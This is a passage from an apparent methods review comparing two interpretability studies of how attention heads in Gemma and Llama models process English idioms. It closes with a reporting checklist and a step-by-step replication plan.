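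Two differences between the studies could reflect real differences between the models. First, eight of Oh and colleagues' 20 idiomatic heads are in layer 0, whereas in Gemma the layer 0 heads have large effects only for "kicked the bucket". The models may distribute idiom processing differently across layers, or the difference could come from the method, since Oh and colleagues also remove what a head does within a single token, which Gomes leaves intact. Second, heads that oppose the figurative reading are rare and weak in Gemma, while the earlier version of the Llama study lists 20 of them, although some may be there only because the list had a fixed length.

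Oh and colleagues and Gomes disagree most clearly about what happens after the early layers. Oh and colleagues conclude from their knockouts that, after layer 4, later tokens no longer use the interpretations stored at the idiom. Gomes holds that the model keeps both readings available there until context determines which one applies, but did not test later layers. Oh and colleagues' results on the direct route favour Gomes's view. When they replaced the vectors at the idiom with those from a figurative paraphrase and restored the original vector at "because", L fell by up to 0.25. Later tokens must therefore get literal information from the idiom without going through "because", although the reported maximum does not show in which layers they read it.

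Both studies use only English sentences, and the largest model in either has eight billion parameters. The sentences are short and follow a few fixed patterns, so the findings may not hold for idioms with changed word order, such as "the beans that she spilled", or for idioms in long texts.

### Reporting checklist

- The exact claim: which model, idioms, sentence frame and score, and whether the circuit consists of heads, connections or token positions.
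- Faithfulness with the full, corrupted and circuit scores behind it, for each idiom as well as on average.
- The circuit's size, and faithfulness at several other sizes.
- A completeness test that removes the same components from the circuit and the full model.
- Results with at least two kinds of replacement value.
- Joint knockouts of heads that may replace each other.
- The average overlap between circuits from at least 100 resamples, with the overlap expected by chance.
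- Every threshold, how the researcher chose it, and the results for neighbouring values.
- Results on idioms and sentence frames that played no part in the search.
- The effects of random heads from the same layers, and of the same heads on familiar literal phrases.

### A replication plan

The most informative replication would apply both methods to the same model and idioms. Gemma 2 2B is a practical choice because it has few heads per layer and Gomes's code already works with it. The same sentences can supply both scores. In "He would kick the bucket because he was so", the vector at "bucket" cannot depend on the words that follow. Researchers can therefore compare it with the vector at "die" in "He would die" and still read F and L at the final "so".

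1. Select 120 idioms that the model knows and for which suitable swaps and word lists exist. Assign 60 to the search, 20 to choosing thresholds and 40 to the final test, with similar word patterns and frequencies in each group.
2. Rank the 40 heads in layers 0 to 4 in four ways, combining each study's intervention with each study's score:

| Intervention | Similarity at "bucket" | log(F / L) at "so" |
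|---|---|---|
| Replace a head's whole output with its average over idioms | new combination | close to Oh and colleagues |
| Replace only what attention moves between tokens, using a swapped sentence | close to Gomes | new combination |

3. Compare the top ten heads from each ranking. Two random lists would share 2.5 heads on average, so sharing three or four means little. Resampling the idioms shows how much each list varies by itself.
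4. Work out what causes any disagreement. If the lists change mainly between columns, the score is responsible. If they change mainly between rows, the intervention is. If all four agree, the differences between the published studies more likely come from the models, idioms or sentence frames.
5. Fix the lists and thresholds, then run all four circuit tests on the 40 held-out idioms. Compare the knockouts with those of 1,000 random sets of ten heads from the same layers, and repeat them on the literal and new phrases from the four-way control.
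6. Repeat the procedure on Llama 3.2 1B. Compare the depth of the effects, what the heads attend to and how their removal changes each score, but not the head numbers.
7. Test the finished circuits in a second English frame without "because". Then repeat the search with German idioms in a model that knows them.

Step 2 needs the most computation. With four swaps for each of the 60 search idioms and up to 480 connections per swap, a search at one threshold takes up to about 115,000 runs per score. Runs for the similarity score can stop at layer 4, and gradient estimates could rule out most connections before the exact search begins.
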